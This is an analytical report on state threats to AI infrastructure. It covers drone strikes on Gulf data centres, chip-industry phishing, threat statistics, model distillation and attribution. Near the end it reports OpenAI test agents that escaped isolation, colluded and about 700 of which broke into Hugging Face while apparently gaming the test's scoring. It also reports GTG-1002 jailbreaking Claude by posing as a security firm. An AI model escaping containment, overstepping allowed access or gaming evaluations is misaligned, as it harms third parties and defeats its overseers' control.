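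Suppose three zones each run at 60% of capacity. If one fails, the other two can split its work and run at 90%. If two fail, the last would need to run at 180%, so it would have to turn away most of the extra work. The UAE came close to this in March. Halverson reports in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* that two of its three zones were badly impaired and the third was working but under strain.

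Stored data has a similar weakness. A customer who keeps copies in two zones loses nothing unless both zones fail. If each zone had a 1% chance of destruction in a year, and the two chances were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. That is a reasonable way to think about electrical fires, since a fire in one building doesn't start another 50 kilometres away. In a war the chances are related. An enemy that has hit one zone may well choose the next one, and 100 kilometres is no obstacle to drones that have already crossed the Gulf. Bahrain lost its first zone in March and its second in April. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report, quotes AWS as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". (AZ stands for availability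 zone.)

A copy in a region far enough away would have survived, but the UAE generally requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country. After the strikes, it let some of them move data abroad.

An AI developer could protect a finished model in the same way, by keeping a copy of the weights elsewhere. Replacing the computers would be much harder, because few other data centres would have enough connected AI chips idle. Bombing an AI data centre would therefore delay a developer's work but might not destroy a model.

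### Was AI the reason?

Iran has mostly given military reasons for attacking Amazon. The IRGC reportedly said it targeted the Bahrain site in March because of work done there for the US military. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* gives the Iranian account that the July strike was retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power station under construction at Darkhovin. NDTV Profit's *Iran Targets Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* reports that the IRGC presented the strike as part of a wider offensive against American-linked assets, and also claimed to have hit a radar and a fighter jet in Jordan.

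The best evidence of a connection with AI is indirect. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an AI newsletter article, notes that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude. The article says the strikes indicate AI's critical role in the American war effort, but it gives no evidence that Claude was running at the damaged sites, and the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The sites were general cloud facilities, which tend to be far smaller than AI data centres. The strikes are better described as attacks on cloud computing, which AI companies and many others use.

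Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for putting military work in commercial data centres. Its publisher, the Quincy Institute, is an American think tank that favours military restraint. Mehr News goes further, arguing that a data centre loses its civilian immunity once it serves military as well as economic purposes. That reasoning would make many data centres targets, because the largest cloud companies all have military customers and a single building may hold both a bank's records and an army's.

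### Threats to Stargate and other AI projects

Iran's threats have been more explicitly about AI. In late March the IRGC published a list of 18 companies it called "legitimate targets", including the chip designer Nvidia and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In early April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened Stargate UAE, a computing centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Nvidia and others. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), the centre is meant to have a capacity of 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due to open in 2026. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) says this was the first time the IRGC had named the project as a possible target.

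TechSpot reports that Zolfaghari said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would respond with the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders. AI made Stargate valuable to the Americans, and therefore useful to threaten, but Zolfaghari's stated concern was Iran's electricity supply. In July, Iran accused the United States of attacking the Darkhovin power station and claimed to have hit Amazon's data centre in Bahrain in return.

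Two other Iranian leaders renewed the threats in the autumn:

- Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, warned Gulf governments and investors in October not to help any AI or data company "aiding invasions or killing children". EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) says he also announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who did. This comes closest to making a company's AI work the reason for an attack.
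- Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, included data centres and AI sites among Iran's targets in an October interview for Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster. On 30 November he told CNN that Iran would strike AI data centres that American companies are building in the region if the war resumed. He named no sites, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, and said the strikes would cause an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929.

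Rezaei almost certainly exaggerates. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that about six analysts consulted by CNN thought sustained attacks could badly hurt the Gulf's economies but would do little harm to the American economy. The Gulf states have about 115 data centres, and networks elsewhere have many alternative routes.

Iran may not need to carry out the threats to get some of what it wants. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, saying "if you hit two, you scare the others off". In September the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were considering spreading the buildings around the country or putting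 some underground. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of AI computing at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the campus would cost at least $250 billion even without such protection. OpenAI, the planned first tenant, had still not signed a lease.

That had not happened by late October. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, although insurance had become much more expensive. Some projects were late, but partly because builders worldwide were competing for the same equipment. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for not signing.

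### Spying on Taiwan's chip industry

Taiwan manufactures many of the chips that American companies design, including most of the advanced ones used for AI. In July 2025 the security firm Proofpoint reported in *Phish and Chips* that several Chinese groups were trying to break into companies connected with the island's chip industry. The report uses temporary names beginning with "UNK_" for groups that Proofpoint has not watched for long.

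| Group | When | Who received the emails | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK_ColtCentury | October 2024 | Legal staff at a Taiwanese chip company | Harmless first messages, probably a prelude to malware |
| UNK_SparkyCarp | November 2024 and March 2025 | A Taiwanese chip company | False security warnings with a link to a fake login page |
| UNK_DropPitch | April and May 2025 | Analysts at several large investment firms | An offer to collaborate from an invented investment firm |
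| UNK_FistBump | May and June 2025 | Recruiters at companies that make, package, test or supply chips | A job application from a supposed graduate student |

UNK_FistBump sent its job applications from hacked accounts at Taiwanese universities. The attached or linked archive contained what looked like a CV. Opening it displayed a CV but also started a genuine, digitally signed program that loaded a malicious file stored beside it. In later emails, the malicious file was Voldemort, a backdoor that receives instructions through Google Sheets, so its traffic can look like ordinary office work.

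UNK_DropPitch's operators seem to have typed their commands by hand, since Proofpoint saw spelling mistakes in them. They looked around the computers they had reached and, if a target seemed interesting, installed a legitimate remote-control tool made by Intel. Proofpoint does not report that any of the groups stole a chip design, or say how many organisations they approached. Particle News, an aggregator, gives an estimate of 15 to 20 and says Beijing denied involvement.

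The bankers are plausible targets because an analyst who follows the chip industry may know which factories are expanding, which customers have placed large orders and where supplies are short. This information could help a government decide where to invest, even though it doesn't explain how to make a chip. Proofpoint thinks the motive was most likely espionage, in support of China's efforts to make its own chips while the United States and Taiwan restrict exports.

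Stealing this kind of knowledge does not interrupt the victim's production, and the thief benefits slowly. A company that steals a manufacturing recipe still needs the machines, many of which are under export controls, and engineers who can make the process work reliably. But it could avoid expensive mistakes by learning which methods failed.

### How sure is Proofpoint about China?

Proofpoint calls the groups "Chinese state-sponsored" in its main findings but usually "China-aligned" elsewhere, and it gives no confidence level for either term. "Sponsored" means that a state supports a group, whereas "aligned" could mean only that the group's targets suit the state's interests.

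The technical evidence fits Chinese espionage but does not show which organisation was responsible. Before UNK_FistBump appeared, Proofpoint had seen only TA415, an established group that it considers state-sponsored, use the Voldemort malware. But UNK_FistBump used a simpler method to load some of its malware and connected directly to a server that TA415 would normally have hidden. Proofpoint tracked the two separately, partly because Chinese groups often share tools. One of UNK_DropPitch's servers had a security certificate associated with other Chinese hacking groups, but Proofpoint could not tell whether the groups shared malware or a supplier of servers.

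*Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, suggests that one group may be a contractor. Proofpoint's chip report had also described this group's infrastructure. Citizen Lab thinks the group probably only breaks into email accounts, and that this "may indicate a specific contract" in a Chinese system that uses civilian companies for state work. The description fits UNK_SparkyCarp best, since it was the one trying to steal logins. If Citizen Lab is right, the group belongs at the second step on the scale, "directed through a contractor". A contractor may also attack whatever its customers ask for, so an attack on a chip company needn't mean that the hackers themselves are interested in chips.

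Proofpoint's report does not single out AI chips. Taiwanese companies also make chips for phones, cars and weapons, and China wants to replace imports of many kinds. The campaigns could help Chinese AI by strengthening the chip industry, but the public evidence does not show that the hackers were looking for AI technology. The files Linwei Ding took from Google were much more clearly about AI.

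## Has state activity against AI grown since 2023?

State activity against AI has probably grown since 2023, but none of the commonly quoted figures measure it. Some count hacking of technology companies in general, and others count hackers who use AI. Those that count attacks on AI models cover copying by companies and researchers, with no proof that a state directed it. Only two of the figures go back to 2023, and neither covers attacks on AI.

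### What the figures count

The most quoted figure comes from the *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) by the American security company CrowdStrike, which attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China. Two other annual CrowdStrike reports, the *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) and the *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), give growth rates. Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft*, reports a Microsoft count that starts in July 2023.

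| Source | Period | What it counted | Figure | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | April 2025 to March 2026 | State-sponsored intrusions on technology companies | Over 58% linked to China | Change over time; whether the hackers wanted AI |
| CrowdStrike | Year to June 2026, against the year before | All intrusions on technology companies | Up 5% | How many were by states or aimed at AI |
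| CrowdStrike | 2024, against 2023 | China-linked activity in all industries | Up 150% | How much of it concerned AI |
| CrowdStrike | 2025, against 2024 | China-linked activity in all industries | Up 38% | How much of it concerned AI |
| CrowdStrike | 2025, against 2024 | Attacks by groups that use AI | Up 89% | Attacks on AI |
| Microsoft, in Zhou | July of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | AI-generated content from hostile states | Over 200 items in July 2025, more than ten times July 2023 | Attacks on AI |
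| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Year to February 2026 | Attempts to extract its models' abilities | "On the rise", with no number | The size of the rise; any role for a state |
| White House memo and joint advisory | Since at least late 2024 | Copying of American models, mostly by Chinese companies | "Industrial-scale"; billions of tokens | Change over time |
| Anthropic | Two overlapping periods in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to Alibaba | From 0.64 million to 1.64 million a day | Growth since 2023; any role for a state |

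Unrelated counts can easily look like a trend, as the US government's figures for North Korean IT workers show. In June 2025, according to TechInformed, the Justice Department said that such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. A month later, a court sentenced Christina Chapman for helping North Korean IT workers get jobs at more than 300. The two figures cover different cases, so the higher one does not reflect a one-month increase.

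### Why 58% is not a growth rate

A share compares groups within one period, so it can't show whether any of them became more active. Suppose states carried out 200 intrusions on technology companies in one year, 100 of them Chinese, and 120 the next year, 70 of them Chinese. China's share would rise from 50% to 58% while the number of Chinese intrusions fell by 30%. In the press release for its June report, CrowdStrike says Chinese groups are "escalating" their espionage against technology companies, but it gives no figure in the release for any earlier year.

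The 58% also leaves out the busiest group. According to TechInformed, the full breakdown was 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia. CrowdStrike had excluded FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, its name for a North Korean operation that places IT workers in foreign companies, because its volume would have skewed the result. Yet the same report attributes 47% of all state-sponsored hands-on intrusions in the sector to FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. If both percentages describe the same kind of intrusion, the remaining groups account for 53%, and China's share of the total is

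0.585 × 0.53 ≈ 31%

North Korea's share would be about 59%, which is almost exactly the figure that made the headlines for China.

It is unclear whether the two percentages measure the same thing. The June report's web page describes "targeted" intrusions, while a podcast page from CrowdStrike (2026) says the 58% is a share of "interactive" ones, in which a person operates inside the victim's network. Leaving out the IT workers is reasonable in a study of espionage, since they mainly want wages. But anyone who sees only the headline will conclude that China carries out most state intrusions on technology companies, when North Korea may well carry out more.

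The percentages could also be based on few intrusions. The smallest total that produces all four is 41 intrusions, 24 of them Chinese. Many larger totals also fit, and neither the web page nor the press release gives the real one. If it is close to 41, a difference of several intrusions between years could easily be chance.

### Technology companies are not AI systems

The technology sector in the June report includes hardware makers, chip companies, software companies and IT consultants, and hackers break into them for many reasons. SUNRISE PANDA, one of the Chinese groups the report names, targeted email systems that might carry government communications, while others wanted a route into the companies' customers. On its web page, CrowdStrike says only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", which it infers from China's aim of technological self-sufficiency. The press release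 makes a much stronger claim in its title, "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". Neither page describes one of these groups taking AI technology.

News coverage overstated the evidence further. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Chinese hackers were increasing their attacks aimed at stealing advanced American AI, but the 58% figure is a share rather than an increase, and it covers technology companies, not just AI. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) was more careful, but it put the 58% next to the 38% growth in China-linked activity, a figure that covers every industry.

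Taken on their own terms, the growth figures do suggest that Chinese state-linked hacking in general has increased a great deal since 2023. If the 150% and 38% count the same thing, activity in 2025 was

2.5 × 1.38 = 3.45

times its 2023 level. But the industries that CrowdStrike singled out for large rises in 2025 were logistics (85%), telecommunications (30%) and financial services (20%). North Korea-linked incidents grew faster still, by 130% in 2025, according to CrowdStrike, partly because FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity doubled.

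Growth has been much slower more recently. In the year to June 2026, intrusions of all kinds rose by about 4%, compared with 27% the year before, and intrusions on technology companies rose by 5%. States were behind 59% of all intrusions on technology companies. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose members apply for jobs at the companies they target, was behind 44%, or about three-quarters of the state total. Changes in the state total therefore mostly reflect how many North Koreans are applying for these jobs.

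A change in state attacks on AI would barely show in Microsoft's general figures. In Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), attacks purely for espionage make up 4% of those with a known motive, while extortion and ransomware make up more than half. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*, the most attacked sectors in the company's 2026 report are government (27%), IT (17%) and research and academia (14%). AI developers would presumably fall under IT, along with many companies that don't build models.

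### Figures that do mention AI

Microsoft's count of AI-generated content is the only one in the table that covers both state activity and AI back to 2023. It includes governments' use of AI as a tool, such as to make fake videos, but not their break-ins at AI companies. The tenfold rise starts from a very low level, since the July 2025 figure of just over 200 implies about 20 items in July 2023. For the most recent year, Zhou reports that the number more than quadrupled, while CircleID reports that it more than doubled. Both can be true, but the second suggests a much smaller rise.

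The 89% figure in the *Global Threat Report* is the increase in attacks by adversaries that use AI. When the *Threat Hunting Report* repeated it in August, CrowdStrike added that attackers also "directly target AI infrastructure", so a reader could easily mistake part of the 89% for a rise in attacks on AI systems.

The *Threat Hunting Report* also sorts AI-related incidents using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack methods that involve AI. Methods for getting access to a model made up 16% of those that CrowdStrike recorded in the year to June 2026. Methods for manipulating or disrupting AI systems, or running up their owners' bills, made up 8%. Of these sources, this one comes closest to counting attacks on AI, but it also includes attackers' use of AI as a tool, most often to write malicious commands. It doesn't separate states from criminals, and it covers only one year. Some of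 the attacks on AI systems also had little to do with AI, such as one in which an intruder exploited a flaw in AI server software to make the computer mine cryptocurrency.

According to eWeek, attackers put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. These attacks clearly targeted AI, but without a count for 2024 or a breakdown by attacker, the figure can't show whether such attacks grew or whether states were involved. None of the figures in the table specifically counts state attacks on AI systems.

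### How much did Alibaba's copying grow?

Anthropic's counts at least cover attacks on one company's models over time. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba for the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June 2026. Its September report attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba for the 92 days from May to July.

28.8 million ÷ 45 = 0.64 million a day

151 million ÷ 92 ≈ 1.64 million a day

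The daily rate of Alibaba's copying appears to have multiplied by about 2.6, but the two periods share the 36 days from 1 May to 5 June. If the earlier count was complete and the traffic was steady, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges fell in those days. The other 128 million fell in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, at about 2.3 million a day. On those assumptions, the daily rate rose to about three and a half times its earlier level.

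Alternatively, the copying may hardly have grown. If Alibaba had sent 1.64 million requests a day from the start, it would have sent about 74 million in the first period, and Anthropic would have found 39% of them. The whole increase would then come from Anthropic finding traffic it had previously missed.

Anthropic probably missed some. Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts and moved to the second after Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. Anthropic also says it strengthened its classifiers, the programs that detect copying, when it launched Fable 5 in June, just after the first period ended. The traffic varied, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic does not date the peak, so it could have been part of a steady climb or a brief surge.

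A daily rate can depend on which dates are chosen. Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu over 17 days, and more than 3 million over ten days in June. If the ten days fall within the 17, Zhipu averaged about 300,000 exchanges a day in that period and under 60,000 a day for the rest. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks in July may likewise reflect a typical two weeks or its busiest.

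A fall in copying could also go unreported. MiniMax had by far the highest total in February, but Anthropic gave no total for it in September, so the published figures would not show even a large drop in MiniMax's use of Claude.

### Why the counts might be rising

If states are attacking AI more often, there should be more incidents of the kind that people would have noticed in any year. The Iranian drone strikes are the clearest example, because a burning data centre would have drawn attention in 2023 too. But the strikes were part of a war and hit general cloud facilities.

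North Korean groups have also tampered with software made for AI developers. CrowdStrike reports that one of them, STARDUST CHOLLIMA, inserted a malicious package into 131 packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI applications. This attack is more closely tied to AI than the axios attack, since few people other than AI developers would install Mastra. In January and February 2026, another North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, put projects on GitHub and elsewhere that ran hidden commands when a programmer opened them in an AI-based code editor. The group was trying to get into cryptocurrency and blockchain companies.

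These attacks could also have increased because there is more AI software to attack. In that case, attacks should rise roughly in line with the use of AI, and the attackers should want the same things as before. The code-editor campaign fits this well, because North Korean hackers were stealing cryptocurrency long before programmers used AI assistants. Criminals have also begun targeting AI tools as their victims adopted them. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) describes malware from August 2025 that looked for three AI programming assistants on infected computers and used those assistants to search for passwords and keys. It also describes a browser extension, with more than 600,000 installations, that collected people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Such attacks add to the number of attacks on AI, but they don't necessarily mean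 that any one system is in more danger. Anthropic could separate the two effects in its own figures by publishing suspected copying as a share of all its traffic.

If better detection explains the rise in counts, they should jump when a defender gets new tools, and some of the newly found activity should turn out to be old. Alibaba's figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. CrowdStrike's figures fit less well. The company says its threat hunters' findings led to more than a million new detections and potential preventions in the year to June 2026, yet it recorded only 4% more intrusions. If it was detecting a larger share of intrusions, the true number may even have fallen. CrowdStrike attributes the plateau to attackers putting more time into fewer, more complex campaigns, and says the risk has not declined. That may be right, but then a rise in the number of intrusions would also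 be poor evidence that the threat had grown.

A wider definition can also produce growth, mostly in whatever it newly includes. The 2026 *Threat Hunting Report* was the first to count automated attacks as well as hands-on ones, in which a person works inside the victim's network. Unless CrowdStrike recounted the previous year the same way, some of the 4% comes from this change. Criminals carried out 65% of hands-on intrusions on technology companies in the June report but only 41% of all intrusions on them in the August one, although the periods covered overlap by nine months. The wider definition may help explain the difference.

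The definition of an attack on AI has also widened. It now includes unauthorised distillation, which providers tolerated from American academics and small developers in 2022 and 2023. Totals depend on how attacks are counted, since the Mastra incident could be one attack or 131. Adding up different companies' lists would count some attacks more than once. For example, Google's reports list the axios compromise under UNC1069, CrowdStrike's list it under STARDUST CHOLLIMA, and Microsoft's attribute it to a state-sponsored North Korean group.

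Companies and governments also have more reason to publish than they did in 2023. This would produce more reports and stronger language, but not necessarily higher counts. Google, Anthropic and the US government made their main accusations of copying between February and September 2026, when distillation was a political issue between Washington and Beijing and there was a market for AI security. CrowdStrike used "likely" on its web page but "steals" in its press release, as one would expect if publicity were part of the purpose. Anthropic says its cases are the "most notable and novel" it has found and are not typical, so the number of cases in its reports is weak evidence of how common such activity is. But publicity motives can't by themselves explain the increase from 28.8 million exchanges to 151 million. At most, they affect which companies and dates Anthropic chooses to report.

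### The missing baseline

None of these sources gives a 2023 figure for state attacks on AI, so they can't establish a growth rate since then. The closest is Google's statement that it saw no direct attacks on leading models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. A single such attack in 2026 would be an increase, but a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

Companies could still reconstruct part of the baseline. Anthropic could run its current classifiers over any records it still has from 2024 and 2025, count suspected copying the same way each month, and report total traffic alongside the counts. Copying of Claude that began before Anthropic could detect it would then appear in the month it happened. CrowdStrike could recount earlier years under its new definition and count separately the intrusions in which hackers looked for models, training data or AI research. Neither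 company could count attacks that left no record, such as copying from purchased conversations.

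## Why is it hard to say who is responsible?

To blame a state for an attack on an AI system, investigators have to identify the attackers, the organisation they worked for, and whether a government was behind that organisation. Technical evidence is often enough to identify the attackers and sometimes their organisation, but it rarely shows what a government ordered. Agencies that do know usually keep their evidence secret.

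### Three steps from an attack to a state

| Step | Question | Useful evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity to operator | Who typed the commands or sent the queries? | Internet addresses, servers, malware, payments, working hours | Victims, security firms, AI and cloud companies |
| Operator to organisation | Whom do they work for? | Real names, photographs, job histories, company records | Security firms, journalists, police |
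| Organisation to state | Did a government order it, pay for it or allow it? | Contracts, intercepted messages, informers | Intelligence agencies, occasionally courts |

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into technical, operational and strategic levels, and argues that uncertainty tends to grow from each level to the next. An investigator can examine the computers to learn how an intruder got in, but attack code rarely reveals a motive.

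A clue is stronger evidence if few people could have left it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared code that was not widely available. Working hours are a weaker clue. American prosecutors noted in 2014 that servers used by five Chinese army officers checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, and stopped at lunchtime. That fits the accusation, but anyone who wanted to frame the officers could have kept the same hours. Rid and Buchanan say that language settings and slang in malware are also fairly easy to fake.

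An attacker's own claim can mislead too. In 2012 attackers made the websites of several large American banks unreachable. According to *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014), a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, while Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians employed by two private companies, and alleged that the companies had worked for the Iranian government. The charges came more than three years after the attacks began, and the government's role was still an allegation.

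One person's carelessness can be enough to identify an organisation. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher traced the handle "cpyy" through registration data to a man called Chen Ping, and then found his photographs online. Pictures in a folder named "office" showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Since an army is part of the state, this also settled the third step. Rid and Buchanan found the evidence convincing, though they report that the security firms FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into hackers' online identities.

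In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, the hackers are easier to identify than any employer. Anthropic traced attacks on about fifty organisations to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group automatically collected American military documents and other material that would interest an intelligence agency. But it did its hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign espionage team. The students may have worked for a contractor, or they may have been building a portfolio for job interviews. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't name a sponsor.

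The third step usually needs evidence from outside the attacked computers. In 1998 American investigators discovered intruders copying files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, and named the operation Moonlight Maze. The investigators began with the computer evidence, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspected buildings, which they used to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider evidence let the investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

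A private company can't order satellite photographs, and an agency that can has good reasons to keep its evidence secret. If it releases an intercepted call, the callers change phones, and an informer who can be identified may be imprisoned or killed. A government can therefore be right to blame a foreign state but unable to show the public why. Outsiders can only judge the claim by the government's record and its wording, such as the September advisory's "likely with Chinese government awareness".

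Investigators also look harder when a break-in does more damage. Rid and Buchanan observe that a company may barely investigate a break-in that seems to have done no harm. A theft of model weights could look equally harmless.

### What the law requires

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its own officials do in that capacity, even if they exceed their orders. For everyone else, the main rule is that the state is responsible if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Canada applies this test, which comes from Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001.

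International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for the group's acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed against the government of Nicaragua. The court held that this support, even together with help in choosing targets, did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because it did not amount to "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", under which a state can be responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it helps to plan the group's general activities as well as paying for them. The International Court of Justice rejected that test in 2007 as a general rule for state responsibility.

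The company in the invented country of Arvania that decided for itself to copy a model, while a ministry paid for the computing, probably did not act for the state in the legal sense. The contras received far more help from the United States, and the International Court of Justice still did not attribute their conduct to it in general. The looser "overall control" test was written for armed groups, not software companies.

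An operation does not become a state's own act just because the state knew about it, but the state may still have broken a separate duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice recognised this duty in 1949, but governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. Even if it does, the United States would have to show that copying a model violates its rights as a state. Distillation through fake accounts breaks a private company's terms and may break domestic fraud laws, but neither breach obviously violates another country's rights.

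Domestic courts can apply yet another test. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding, for example, did not require government involvement. So a public statement that a state was "behind" an attack may meet one legal test and fail another.

### Counting one clue twice

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose an American developer suspects that an Arvanian company called Orlo is copying its model. Judging from earlier campaigns, the developer gives Orlo a 20% chance of being responsible, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. It then finds two clues:

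- The accounts use internet addresses from Orlo's last campaign. This is five times as likely if Orlo is responsible as if somebody else is.
- The accounts pay with the same batch of virtual cards as last time. This is four times as likely if Orlo is responsible.

Each clue multiplies the odds:

0.25 × 5 × 4 = 5

5 ÷ (1 + 5) ≈ 83%

The developer then learns that both the addresses and the cards come from a reseller. Anyone who uses the reseller's addresses also pays with its cards, so the cards add nothing to what the addresses had already shown:

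0.25 × 5 = 1.25

1.25 ÷ (1 + 1.25) ≈ 56%

Even this overstates the evidence for the accusation. If the reseller has many other customers, the addresses also strengthen the case by less than a factor of five.

The starting estimate matters as much as the clues:

| Starting estimate | Both clues independent | Second clue adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 21% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% |

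Two analysts with the same evidence can reach very different conclusions if one already distrusts Orlo. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical example in which Saudi investigators trace an attack to Shia activists in Saudi Arabia and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them.

All these percentages concern the company. If there is a 10% chance that an Arvanian ministry directed Orlo, supposing that Orlo did it, then the chance that the ministry directed the campaign through Orlo is

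0.83 × 0.10 ≈ 8%

The developer could be fairly confident about the company and still have almost no case against the government.

Public reports that blame the same group can share a source. In October 2026 Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for breaking into ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. ConnectWise reached the same conclusion, but on evidence "including threat intelligence shared by Microsoft", according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). The two statements are therefore not fully independent confirmations.

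### Who copied the model?

Resellers make distillation especially hard to attribute because AI companies mostly see the reseller's accounts. An account may carry requests from several customers at once, as some did for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some accounts don't belong to the reseller. Thieves steal API keys from legitimate customers, and Anthropic points out that the activity then appears to come from the key's owner. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that his requests blended in with the owners' ordinary traffic.

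Anthropic says it tries to trace a network of proxy accounts to an organisation instead of just banning the accounts one by one. The content of the requests should help more than the addresses, because a reseller can supply accounts and payment cards to many customers, but a customer normally writes its own prompts, such as the fixed instruction Anthropic found in each of Alibaba's requests. Two companies could still use the same prompt, for instance if an engineer changed jobs or published it.

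Another approach is to examine the finished copy. But a model that calls itself Claude, as Kimi K3 reportedly did, may have learned the name from stolen answers, web pages, a public dataset or another model that had learned from Claude.

Researchers have looked for subtler traces in the text that models write. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. The task was easier because the true author was always one of the five. In the same year Somin Wadhwa and colleagues tried the harder task of identifying a small distilled model's teacher from a list of candidates. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues, but the student models did pick up their teachers' grammatical patterns. A model that learned from several teachers, or from one not on the list, would be harder to trace.

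Even a good test would lead to false accusations. In a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 100 models had trained on Claude's answers, and a test detected 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 80. It would flag 18 models correctly and 4 wrongly, so about one accusation in five would be false.

A provider can make copying easier to detect by planting a watermark, a statistical pattern in its model's choice of words that readers don't notice. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked answers picks up traces of the pattern. In their tests, they could detect these traces with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But a watermark only shows where the text came from. A model would carry the same traces whether its developer bought logged conversations, downloaded them from a public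 site, or ran thousands of fake accounts.

### An attack by OpenAI's own agents

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing on hacking tasks. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

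A team of 700 would fall between a leading state agency's ordinary and top-priority operations on RAND's scale, so an investigator who saw only the intruders at Hugging Face could reasonably have suspected a state. The usual questions of who carried out the attack and who ordered it would also have been little help, because the operator was software and the organisation that owned it had not ordered the attack.

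OpenAI could solve the case because it had records of what its agents did. Australia may have waited longer for an answer. It said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June (The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, 2026). Investigators now have to consider whether an apparent spying operation is a badly contained experiment, and the AI developer may be the only one who can tell them.

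### GTG-1002 and the demand for evidence

Anthropic's best-known attribution of an attack to a state came in November 2025, when it said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

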